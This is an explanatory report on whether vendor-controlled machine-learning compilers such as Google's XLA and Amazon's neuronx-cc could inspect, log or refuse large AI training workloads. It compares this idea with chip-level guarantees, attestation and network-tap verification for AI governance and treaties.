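# Vendor-controlled machine-learning compilers as a place to inspect, log or refuse AI workloads

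## How a model becomes code that an AI chip runs

A machine-learning compiler is a program that translates an AI model into instructions for one kind of chip. Developers usually write the model in Python, a programming language that AI chips do not run directly. These chips, called accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google has its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon has Trainium.

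Google and Amazon write the compilers that normally turn models into code for their AI chips. Regulators, cloud providers or inspectors under a future treaty might want to use these compilers as checkpoints. In this arrangement, called a compiler check here, the vendor's compiler would inspect, log or refuse a workload (any job a user wants to run) before producing code for the chip. Whether this could work depends on how software gets onto the chip.

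### From Python to the chip

Developers write a model in a framework, such as PyTorch or Google's JAX, which is a library that provides the model's mathematical building blocks. JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* describes four stages that follow. JAX first traces the developer's function, recording the mathematical operations in its Python code. Tracing usually requires only the shape (say, 16 rows by 64 columns) and number type of each input array, not the data itself. JAX then rewrites this record in a format called StableHLO. The compiler turns that into an executable, the compiled code for the target chip. Finally, the chip runs the executable on the real arrays.

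JAX records a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each connection is an array that passes from one operation to the next. A graph compiler takes the whole graph and produces code for it. Google's graph compiler is XLA, and an open-source project, OpenXLA, now maintains its shared parts. XLA works internally on a format called HLO, which OpenXLA's *XLA Terminology* also lists as an accepted input. Frameworks give XLA their graphs in StableHLO, a versioned format related to HLO.

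XLA works in passes, each of which rewrites part of the graph. According to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, the early passes are the same for every chip and include steps such as removing duplicate calculations. A back end for the particular chip then makes further changes and generates the instructions. The CPU and GPU back ends that come with XLA use LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit. Google's TPU back end is closed-source.

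The instructions come in kernels, small programs that run on the accelerator and each do one piece of the work. Much of the compiler's job is deciding where one kernel ends and the next begins. OpenXLA's introductory guide gives the example of multiplying *y* by *z*, adding *x* and summing the result. Without XLA, the GPU runs three kernels, writing each intermediate result to memory and reading it back. XLA fuses the three into one kernel and keeps the intermediate values on the chip. OpenXLA considers fusion XLA's most important optimization, because moving data usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

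Compiling a model and running it are separate steps that different software can perform. OpenXLA's *PJRT C++ Device API Overview*, which documents the interface between frameworks and chips, distinguishes an executable that software can store for later from a loaded executable, which is in memory and ready for inputs. The runtime places an executable on the chip and starts it. The runtime's loader accepts or rejects the file. On TPUs, Google's libtpu library contains both the compiler back end and the runtime.

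On Trainium, according to AWS's *What is the Neuron Graph Compiler (neuronx-cc)?*, the framework writes the model out as an HLO file, the compiler neuronx-cc turns that into a NEFF file, and the Neuron Runtime loads the NEFF and runs it on the chip's cores. Most users never call neuronx-cc themselves because a plug-in for their framework does it.

### Eight lines of JAX on a rented TPU

Google does not document the internal formats of its TPU compiler, but users can set options that make it write out its intermediate stages. Patrick Toulme did this in *From JAX to VLIW*, using a TPU v6e rented from Google Cloud for under a dollar. The test program was eight lines of JAX that imitate a small attention block, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. It multiplies two matrices, rescales each row (RMS normalization), turns each row into positive numbers that sum to one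 (softmax), and multiplies by another matrix.

The first HLO graph has about 25 operations, and a patient person can read it. One line, without its annotations, is `%dot.10 = f32[16,64] dot(%Arg_0.1, %Arg_1.2)`. It multiplies the first two inputs and produces a 16-by-64 array of 32-bit numbers. The inputs measure 16 by 64 and 64 by 64, so a reader can calculate that this step takes 2 × 16 × 64 × 64, or 131,072, arithmetic operations. The annotations give Toulme's name for the step ("matmul_1"), the path of the Python file and the line number. The developer chooses those names and could choose others. The graph doesn't include the numbers inside the input arrays, because they arrive only when the program runs.

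XLA then ran 71 passes over the graph. An early one replaced a division by 64 with a multiplication by 0.015625, which takes less computation. Another relabeled the matrix multiplications as convolutions. Toulme suggests this is probably because the same part of the chip handles both. The fusion passes had the largest effect, reducing about 25 operations to six, and a further merge left five fused kernels. The resulting graph is harder to follow but still legible. It lists the operations inside each kernel, the copies between the main memory and the faster memory on the chip, and an estimate of how many clock cycles each kernel will take.

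Next the TPU back end translated each kernel into LLO, a lower-level format whose commands correspond to physical parts of the chip. The chip has separate units for matrix multiplication, arithmetic on rows of numbers, and shuffling data between lanes, as well as engines that copy data in and out. For the kernel that Toulme followed in detail, LLO went through 78 more passes. These produced bundles, which are groups of instructions that the chip carries out at the same moment. Engineers call this design VLIW, for "very long instruction word". The compiler must work out in advance which instructions can safely go together, because the hardware doesn't check this. One bundle in the trace starts a copy from main memory, loads three pieces of data from on-chip memory and sets up three values.

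The five kernels came to 71, 10, 56, 65 and 48 bundles, which gives Toulme's total of 250. Another 174 bundles make up a top-level program that calls the kernels in order and fetches data while they run.

Much less of the model is recognizable in the bundles. Toulme's text dump still has readable command names, and in the ten-bundle kernel the constant 0.015625, or 1/64, shows that the program is averaging over 64 values. But most of the rest is registers and memory addresses, from which a reader has to reconstruct the mathematics. The chip receives binary code. Reading that code without the compiler's help requires the instruction set, which lists the commands the chip can execute and their binary encoding.

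Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* outlines the same sequence, from JAX graph to HLO to LLO to VLIW code, so the toy program in the trace followed the normal route. Google has also made the lower end of this sequence easier to inspect. In March 2026, it announced in *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* that its profiler, a tool for finding why a program is slow, would display the bundles.

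Unlike real models, Toulme's program contains no handwritten kernels. Developers write these when the compiler's own code is too slow, using a kernel language such as Pallas, which is part of JAX. MaxText's *JAX, XLA, and Pallas* explains that a separate compiler, Mosaic, translates the Pallas kernel into LLO and joins it to the LLO from the rest of the model. (MaxText is Google's open-source reference code for training large language models.) The kernel appears in the HLO graph only as a custom call, a node that has inputs and outputs but whose contents graph-level analysis does not cover.

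Such nodes are common. MaxText uses a hand-tuned Pallas attention kernel by default during training, so many people run Pallas code without having written any. Until recently, Google's profiler could not show what was inside these nodes. Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (June 2026) describes an update that displays a custom call's intermediate code if the user turns on two debugging options before compiling.

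### When compiling happens, and how much at a time

JAX normally compiles just in time. The first time a function is called with inputs of a given shape, JAX traces and compiles it, then keeps the result to reuse in later calls with matching inputs. MaxText wraps an entire training step in one such function, which computes the model's prediction, its error and how to adjust every weight. The compiler therefore runs at the start, and the chips may then repeat the same program for weeks without the compiler running again.

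Developers can also compile ahead of time, on a different machine. In one example from MaxText's *Features and diagnostics*, a single computer with no TPU compiles the training step of a model with 16 billion parameters for two groups of 256 TPUs. In another, the developer saves the compiled step to a file, and the cluster loads it later. The file fixes the size of the model, the amount of data per step and the schedule for the learning rate. Some other settings stay open until the run. (For GPUs, MaxText still needs a machine with a GPU of the same kind to do the compiling.)

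One person can compile a program and another can run it months later in a different place. MaxText warns that if the cluster has a different version of libtpu from the one that compiled the file, the program will probably still run, without an error message. JAX's documentation also warns users never to load executables from untrusted sources, since just loading one may run arbitrary code on their machine. A compiler's refusal can therefore block a workload only if the loader also rejects files that did not come through the check.

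How much of the model reaches the compiler at once also varies. By default, PyTorch runs "eagerly", sending operations to the chip one at a time as the Python code reaches them. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *TorchTPU*, describe how Google brought this style to TPUs. One mode sends single operations and waits after each, which is slow but useful for finding bugs. A second sends single operations without waiting. A third groups operations into larger chunks as the program runs, and is 50 to over 100 percent faster than the second. Users who want top speed can have PyTorch capture the full graph and pass it to XLA as StableHLO.

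With a full graph, the compiler receives a whole training step at once. In the single-operation modes, it receives one operation at a time, such as a multiplication and then an addition, so a check would have to reconstruct the workload from that sequence. The sequence would also be incomplete, because operations that are already compiled don't go through the compiler again. The eager modes share a cache of such operations, and Google is building a library of precompiled kernels for standard operations, which would let users skip some compiling.

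### Secure boot, attestation and the programs that come later

Accelerators already have security features that establish what software they run, but someone might still turn to the compiler because these features cover a narrower set of software than their names suggest.

At start-up, a chip with secure boot verifies the digital signature on its firmware, the built-in software that manages the hardware, and starts only firmware that the manufacturer signed. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this process on Nvidia GPUs that have a Foundation Security Processor. The security processor boots first, then authenticates and starts the next piece of firmware, which loads the firmware for the GPU's management processor.

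Attestation lets an outsider confirm what software the hardware has loaded, using a signed report that the hardware produces. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail the version on Nvidia's H100, where attestation supports a mode that protects customers' data from the machine's owner. The report contains the GPU's identity, measurements (fingerprints) of its firmware, and its security settings. A customer can use it to spot firmware that has a valid signature but is out of date or revoked.

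The customer's own program is not on that list. Gu and colleagues note that AI applications run in the protected mode without any changes, which shows how little the mechanism has to do with what those applications are. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. According to an answer on the company's developer forum, in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the attestation does not directly check even the kernel driver, the software on the host computer that operates the GPU. A GPU could pass all of these tests and then train any model its user likes. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable on a chip that runs customers' programs, because the manufacturer signs the firmware before most of those programs exist.

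Researchers have studied the later stage separately. *SAGE* (2022) calls the problem verifiable code execution, which means guaranteeing that a given piece of code ran on an untrusted GPU without tampering. The survey *SoK* (2024) covers run-time attestation, which checks a program's code and the order of its steps while it executes. Both approaches can show that the intended program ran, but someone has to analyze the program to determine whether it was a weather model or a forbidden training run. The compiler is one place to do this analysis, since it receives the program after the chip has booted and before the program runs, often as a fairly readable graph.

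### Inspecting, logging and refusing

A compiler check could inspect, log or refuse a workload. Inspecting means analyzing the program to reach a finding about it, such as that it is a training step for a language model of a certain size. Logging means recording that finding, along with who compiled the program and when, so that someone else can examine it later. Refusing means withholding the executable.

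Compilers already inspect programs, keep logs and refuse some code in limited ways, for engineering reasons. JAX can retrieve the compiler's count of the arithmetic operations a program will take, although its documentation describes the count as a debugging aid that may change from one day to the next. Amazon's neuronx-cc writes its messages to a log file. XLA rejects functions whose array sizes it cannot determine in advance.

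Inspection can be useful for governance even if it is sometimes wrong, provided a person follows it up. A log is useful only if the user cannot edit it or switch it off. Refusal has the strictest requirements, because a false alarm stops legitimate work and because refusing achieves nothing if the user has another way to get code onto the chip.

Whether the compiler needs to inspect, log or refuse workloads depends on the aim. To block work that its terms forbid, a cloud provider would need the compiler to refuse it. Treaty inspectors might want to confirm that a data center declared for running finished models is not training new ones, and a log could be enough for that if they trust it. Perhaps the most obvious aim is to detect very large training runs, meaning those whose total arithmetic exceeds some threshold. A single compilation is not enough to detect them, because the compiled step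 may be identical whether the cluster repeats it ten times or a million. The inspector would also need to know how many chips ran the program and for how long, and would have to get those figures from the runtime or the data center's records.

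## The case for checking workloads in the vendor's compiler

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to make the compiler itself the checkpoint, but several works come close. Together they supply most of the argument and many of the components it would need. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should regulate the most advanced AI partly through the companies that provide computing power. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that treaty inspectors could classify workloads by reading their code. Google already runs a system that blocks most of the company's production software unless a locked-down build system produced it.

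### What cloud providers can't see

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they track who uses their machines and how much. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether workloads match what the customers declared. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Banks similarly identify customers, keep records and block illicit transfers.

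Providers could do much of this with data they already collect. Bills record how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and power use and network traffic give some indication of what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used such data to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial data center, because researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves on a few hardware setups. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator.

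Heim and colleagues found that providers don't collect customers' code, training data or model settings, and have designed their services so that they usually can't. An enforcer can therefore close an account easily but can't refuse one particular model. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might automatically refuse to run unapproved AI software, but rate this as impossible at present unless the provider looks at customers' code or data.

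A compiler check is meant to fill this gap. The compiler already receives a model's operations and array shapes, and is probably the only part of the vendor's software that needs to read the customer's model.

Scher and Thiergart discuss the same kind of reading, but by people. Inspectors with enough access to the code could tell whether it was a forbidden training run, and this would need little new technology. The cost is secrecy. In the futures where countries would want such inspections, Scher and Thiergart think AI code could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A compiler could do the reading automatically and report only its finding. It would also see less than a human inspector with full access, since a JAX training graph normally contains the shapes of the model's weights but not their values. (The design of the model would still be visible to the compiler, and some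 companies guard that closely too.)

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking whether code has the structure of gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. In the compiler's graph, such code would probably appear as a program that takes in the weights, computes an error and returns altered weights of the same shapes.

### Why the compiler is a convenient place

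Work for TPUs already goes through the vendor's compiler, XLA. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, every route for running trained models on TPUs ends in XLA, whether the developer starts from JAX or PyTorch. Developers are also used to this compiler rejecting their programs. Google's *Troubleshooting TensorFlow* lists the error they get when a graph contains an operation that has no TPU version. A refusal on policy grounds would also appear as a failed compilation.

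One company can also change the check for everyone. XLA's shared parts are open source, so anyone could delete a check placed there and rebuild the compiler. A check in the closed TPU back end would be harder to remove, and only Google releases new versions of that back end. If developers found a new way to train models, Google could update the rules in its next release. Old releases would keep working on old chips, but a new generation of chips usually needs new back-end code, and the vendor could introduce the check then.

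A compiler check could start reading programs on the chips that data centers have now, while building checks into hardware is slower. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, sketched a security module that would block a chip unless its firmware, software and, where required, license are valid. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes circuits that might one day permit only approved workloads, but notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace what is already installed. Some hardware schemes might also read programs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, lists scanning the kernels a chip executes as one way to count its operations.

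On a rented TPU or Trainium chip, the company that writes the compiler also owns the machine and bills the customer. One compilation doesn't reveal how long a training run lasts, so it helps that the company can compare the compiler's logs with how long the chips ran.

The idea is decades old. On the Burroughs B6700, a mainframe computer, programs set the registers that limited which memory they could use. The designers therefore had to ensure that only programs from trusted compilers could run, and they let only those compilers label a file as code. Burroughs later became part of Unisys, whose mainframes still work this way. Unisys' *Secure MCP Environment* describes an operating system that lets only authorized compilers create code files and only certified files run. According to Unisys' *Compiler Status*, the system stops any program other than an authorized compiler that tries to write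 to a permanent code file.

Both systems also show how this protection can fail. UC Davis' *Failure to Detect Change to File Type* explains that the B6700 did not check the integrity of a file's label while the file was on tape, so users could pass off their own files as compiler output. A modern design would need a cryptographic signature instead of a label. On the Unisys machines, an operator can give any program the status of a compiler, so the protection depends on how well the system controls who can grant that status.

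A more recent case is Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running models on devices, whose compiler originally accepted only certain model architectures. Google, which sells these products under the Coral brand, dropped the restriction in April 2019, explaining that a more open compiler had been users' "number one request" (Coral, 2019). The restriction was probably technical, not a governance measure, but the case shows that a vendor can ship a compiler that accepts only approved kinds of model, and that customers may quickly push back.

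### A design, step by step

Suppose a cloud provider requires a license to train any language model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), and a customer wants to train one with 120 billion.

The closest working model for checking workloads in the vendor's compiler is Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. Borg schedules jobs across Google's data centers, and Google built the authorization check to stop a rogue employee, or someone using a stolen account, from running code that could reach users' data.

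The customer first submits the graph, along with an account name, the number and type of chips, and a statement of what the job is for. Heim and colleagues recommend collecting such statements because they give the provider a specific claim to test. Any hand-written kernels must be in a form the compiler can read, because if the customer could attach finished machine code, the compiler would approve code it had not examined.

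The compiler then applies the policy, before optimization makes the graph harder to follow. In this case it adds up the sizes of the weight arrays and gets 120 billion. Because the program also returns updated weights, the compiler classifies the job as training and checks for a license. If there is none, it refuses the job. An unclear case could go to a person, as Heim and colleagues suggest for low-confidence classifications.

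Scher and Thiergart mention a stricter version in which a regulator approves every workload. That would be hard to fit with how people write AI software, because JAX recompiles whenever the input shapes change and a developer may try dozens of variations in a day. Google similarly lists the iterative development of machine-learning code among the cases that don't suit human review before deployment, and uses other controls there. An automatic policy would be faster than a reviewer, but the provider would probably still need to exempt small experiments.

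Next, the compiler builds the executable where the customer can't interfere. Google's build system runs in an environment isolated from the employees who start the builds. Because building software can involve running arbitrary code, Google also hardened the system so that one build can't affect another. For a compiler check, isolation is also meant to guarantee that the compiler compiles the same graph it inspected. Otherwise a customer could submit a harmless graph for inspection and then swap in another.

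The provider then signs and logs the result. For each build, Google's system issues a signed certificate that records the source code, the build settings and a hash of the output (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). A certificate from a compiler check could also record the customer's account, the compiler's finding, the policy version, the approved number of chips and an expiry date.

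Deciding how much the log should keep is harder. Google retains the readable source code of its own jobs for at least 18 months, but an AI company may not want a cloud provider to hold the design of its unreleased model for that long. The log could instead contain only the graph's hash, while the customer keeps the graph. If investigators later asked the customer for the graph, they could use the hash to confirm that they had received the right one. This would work only if the customer had a duty to keep the graph.

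Finally, the loader verifies the signature and rejects any file that is unsigned, altered or out of date. Borg's central controller similarly checks each job against the policy before giving it the credentials it needs to communicate with other services, even if the employee who submitted it has permission to do so. Google also sells its cloud customers a similar check, which can require that an approved system built the software and that particular parties signed it. These products establish where software came from and who approved it, but determining what kind of computation it performs would be new.

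Approvals also need a limit, or the customer could reuse one signed training step forever. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a prototype that allows each approval to work only once. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. A separate authority encrypts each job and gives it a sequence number. A gate in front of the accelerator holds the whole job until it has verified it, accepts only numbers higher than the last, and then starts the accelerator itself. In a test with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that had been tampered with or used before. It added about ten microseconds to each start.

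Each of those jobs was a single matrix multiplication, and one pass through the model took 210 of them. Asking an authority to approve every step of a long training run would be excessive. A provider could instead approve one launch on, say, 512 chips for 30 days, after which the customer would have to ask again. The renewals would also give the provider a record of how long the run lasted.

Google's system has two other features worth copying. In an emergency, employees can override the check, but they must give a reason, and the system logs the job and alerts the security team. A separate process checks jobs that may still be running against the current policy at least once a day. Training can last months, so a check only at the start could miss a later policy change.

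The signature check in the loader is the step that casts the most doubt on the claim that a compiler check needs no new silicon. Inspecting and logging can be done in software, but rejecting unsigned files requires a loader that the customer can't replace, so the loader must run on a machine that the provider controls or in firmware on the chip.

### Compiling as a service or on the customer's machine

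The vendor's ability to check workloads depends heavily on where the compiler runs. If it runs on the provider's servers, customers send in a graph and get back an executable. If customers install it as a library on a machine they control, the vendor may never learn what they compiled.

AWS's *create-compilation-job* describes a service in which a customer uploads a trained model, and AWS compiles it for a chosen chip and saves the result to the customer's storage. Supported chips include first-generation Trainium. The service only takes trained models, so a training run would not pass through it. Qualcomm's *Compiling Models* describes a similar service, which compiles models for phone chips and lets developers download the result.

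Google has moved in the other direction. Until 2021, customers could reach the computers attached to Cloud TPUs only over a network. *New Cloud TPU VMs make training your ML models on TPUs easier* (Spiridonov, 2021) announced that customers could now run their own code on those computers, with full administrator ("root") access and libtpu installed as a library. One early customer reported that training became twice as fast. Similarly, the Edge TPU's compiler was available only through a website until Google released a downloadable version, as *May 2019 Updates* (Coral, 2019) reported. That release came seven weeks after Google lifted the restriction on model architectures.

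If only compiling moved back to a service, customers might keep some of that speed, because a long training run rarely uses the compiler after the start. The delay would matter more to developers who recompile often and to anyone using PyTorch's eager modes.

How well each arrangement works depends on the user. An honest user follows the rules and reports accurately. A careless one may not know the rules, or may run an old version of the software. A hostile one tries to get a forbidden workload onto the chip.

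| User | Compiler run as a service | Compiler shipped as a library |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Can inspect, log and refuse | Can inspect, log and refuse |
| Careless | Can inspect, log and refuse | Can inspect and refuse if the version is current; logs may disappear with the rented machine |
| Hostile | Can inspect and log what the user submits, though the user may disguise it; can refuse effectively only if the loader rejects unsigned files | No reliable inspection, logging or refusal |

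The library works poorly against hostile users because they have root access. They can modify it, block it from sending logs, or install an older copy without the check. A service keeps the policy and the log out of their reach, but they can compile elsewhere unless the loader checks signatures.

Even a library might make cheating riskier. If a provider bills a customer for running 512 TPUs for a month but has no record of a compilation, it has a reason to ask questions. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an executable that the customer compiled earlier on another machine, or the customer may have made a careless mistake and would probably correct it. A hostile user would have to prepare a convincing explanation.

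### The legal authority to log or refuse

A provider could get much of the authority it needs from its contracts. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep the machines working or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues think that even collecting measurements such as chip usage would require clear terms on how the provider gathers, stores and uses them. A model's graph reveals far more, so a provider would need the customer's explicit agreement to log findings from it. The same contract could list the workloads that the compiler will refuse. Providers already close the accounts of customers who break their terms, and Heim and colleagues suggest adding conditions on AI development to those terms.

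However, a large AI company could negotiate different contract terms or switch to a provider without a compiler check. A government that wanted every provider to log or refuse workloads would have to require it by law.

The United States went some way toward this in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report very large computing clusters. The order also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to direct that providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department then proposed rules that would make providers verify foreign customers' identities. Yet Heim and colleagues, writing while the order was in force, found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might later misuse. The powers to cut off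 access covered foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, and did not apply to risks from models developed in the United States. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Requiring a provider to hand over records it already has is also different from requiring it to build an inspection tool. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) discusses this problem for monitoring software on chips, using the example of the 2016 dispute in which the FBI insisted that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case, so the case didn't settle whether the government could compel Apple's help. A compiler check could raise the same question if an agency relied on older, general powers to make Google write one. A new law that specifically required the check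 would be a firmer basis.

Such a law would also have to specify what the compiler may report and to whom. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to object over privacy and trade secrets, and recommend that monitoring collect only a few critical facts, such as whether a training run exceeds a threshold. That suits a compiler that reports a finding without sharing the graph. They also ask who would verify and why anyone should trust the verifier. These questions would be especially difficult under a treaty, because inspectors from one country might have to rely on a compiler written by a company in another.

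## The case for checking at the chip or from outside it

Inspectors have little reason to trust a compiler from a rival country, and a determined user may be able to bypass it. Most research on verifying AI agreements instead proposes checking the program where it runs, whether in the chip, in a device beside it, or on the cables that leave the server.

The main argument is that a rule enforced when code is compiled will fail unless something also checks the code where it runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes this point about monitoring software on the computers that manage the accelerators. Such software can keep a hard-to-fake, signed record of each job, but a developer can run other software that keeps no record. A compiler check has the same weakness unless the loader rejects files that the checked compiler didn't produce.

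Even with such a loader, the compiler decides whether the program is allowed, so everyone has to trust it. Researchers who favor checks at the chip want to make that decision where the program runs, so that the user's choice of compiler no longer matters.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious of these proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which David Dalrymple of the British research funder ARIA first developed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor" that would check what the chip is doing and sign statements about it. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret signing keys and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable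 the chip.

To enforce a rule, the second processor needs a way to stop the accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls this second processor the "secure processor" and describes an interlock that blocks any instruction the secure processor has not marked as permitted. In the 2025 design, the interlock sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, so code from a user's homemade compiler would still have to pass through it.

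The interlock could also help to measure the total size of a training run. A compiler can't do this because it may compile a training step only once, however many times the step runs. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes avoiding this double counting by having each interlock keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. Data arrives with the sender's list of counts, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher figure for each chip. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

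A developer might try to reset the operation count by exporting a half-trained model and feeding it back in as new data. To prevent this, an auditor could approve incoming data, or the system could delay it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations.

Counting an accelerator's operations is easier than finding out what they are for, because an accelerator in the middle of a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications. One solution is for the developer to declare the operations as a graph, either in full before the job starts or one at a time as it runs. The guarantee processor would then recompute random pieces and compare the results. It would need roughly 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU's computing power to double-check one of the GPU's 192 main computing units.

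The declared graph would resemble the one XLA already receives, and developers might be able to adapt software such as PyTorch to produce it. The framework or compiler would supply a readable account of the program, and the guarantee processor would test whether that account was true. The amount of data could be a problem. If each of 100,000 accelerators ran ten kernels a second and recorded one kilobyte per kernel, the record would grow by a gigabyte every second, so the devices would have to summarize the data while running.

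Another version is even closer to a compiler check. The accelerator would accept work only through a framework with a limited set of functions, and developers might have to enter the model's size and number of layers before they could start. The important difference from today's compilers is that developers could not bypass the framework.

FlexHEGs also address the problem that inspectors may distrust the vendor. The guarantee processor's design would be open source, and the processor would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties, such as the member states of a treaty, had signed them. It could also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip whenever one was overdue.

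No existing hardware meets these requirements. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, state attackers can probably break the best enclosures sold today, though the cost per device is unknown. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. In 2024, a team was building a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, but did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

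### Certificates for declared workloads

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a scheme that doesn't use a second processor. The scheme uses secure boot to ensure that each machine starts with trusted system software, and tamper-evident hardware to reveal any interference.

When an operator loads a job, they attach a declaration in a fixed format. It gives the type of job, training or inference (running a finished model), and the places in memory that will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. The system software then compares the declaration with the code and with what the chips do. For example, chips in a training job repeatedly combine results through an operation called an all-reduce, so that pattern would be suspicious in a job declared as inference.

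The software can then test whether the job meets the rules, for example whether the model passed a required safety evaluation, and sign a certificate stating the result. Or it can sign a log that inspectors analyze later on a computer both sides trust.

An operator could still run a forbidden job and delete its certificate. To reveal this, each chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued, in storage that only the trusted software can change. Or inspectors could check whether the certificates account for all the time the chips ran. If a data center ran 1,000 chips continuously for 30 days, it used 720,000 chip-hours. If its certificates cover only 500,000, the operator has to explain the rest. Inspectors would also need to know how many chips the operator has, including any in undeclared data centers.

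Operators could also build a cluster that mixes compliant chips with chips that lack the software, so the compliant chips would have to check one another's credentials before working together.

Much of this is bookkeeping, and versions of the necessary security features already exist. The unsolved problem is confirming what the code does when the operator has tried to disguise it, and a compiler check would face it too. The system software has the advantage that it can monitor the job as it runs and compare the program with its behavior. But inspectors must trust the chip and its supplier, which could be difficult if the supplier is from the country they are inspecting.

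### Evidence from outside the chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that rival states will not trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

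Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording evidence at the cables instead. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The taps would send inspectors only hashes of that traffic, and the operator would keep the traffic itself.

Later, the inspectors would choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data and the details needed to repeat the computation. These would go into an isolated computing environment inside the operator's facility, where each side has its own computers. Both sides' computers would rerun the job and check, for example, that an approved model produced the recorded answer. A verdict would leave the facility only if the two sides' computers agreed.

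Both sides would have to trust only very simple equipment, such as splitters that copy a light signal by joining two glass fibers, and optical links that carry data in one direction. Both sides could inspect these parts, with a microscope if necessary.

Random sampling keeps the inspectors' work manageable. If 1 percent of an operator's records were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Being caught once would be enough to expose a state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply. Inspectors could also reexamine old records with better software, so a cheater's records would have to pass future tests as well as current ones. A compiler that refuses workloads can't benefit from later tests in this way, because it has to decide before the program runs.

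Cankaya presents the system as a draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. The system depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop data from bypassing the taps, including by radio or through the power lines. It also requires the operator to account for almost everything the servers send out. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and the two governments would need an agreed procedure for finding out which.

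The taps would sit on the servers' outside connections. The links between chips carry far more data, and an array of numbers copied from those links means little by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers tapping closer to the chips and recording the kernels sent to them. Inspectors would then have to show that those kernels came from the code the operator declared.

The inspectors could compile the declared code themselves and compare the result with the recorded kernels, but that might require a compiler both sides trust. They could instead work backward from the kernels to the original code. Neither method has been fully worked out. Inspectors would also rerun a sample of kernels to confirm that the chip's instructions do what its maker claims. Moving the evidence outside the chip therefore may not remove the need for a trusted compiler or a documented instruction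 set.

### How close these mechanisms are to use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear way to build them. Some mechanisms receive two ratings because one version is easier than another.

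| Rating | Examples from Ansari's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; classifying the workloads of cooperative users; rough power monitoring; physical inspection; closing cloud accounts |
| Near-term | Classifying workloads that users try to disguise; identity checks on cloud customers; locating chips through software; attestation with existing commercial features |
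| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; attesting to what a workload does; proving how a model was trained; flexHEGs; off-switches built into the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties sign; limits built into chips on communication with other chips |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. A government regulating companies on its own territory can rely on billing records, identity checks and the power to close accounts. Rival states would want operation counters, proofs of training or flexHEGs, all of which require R&D.

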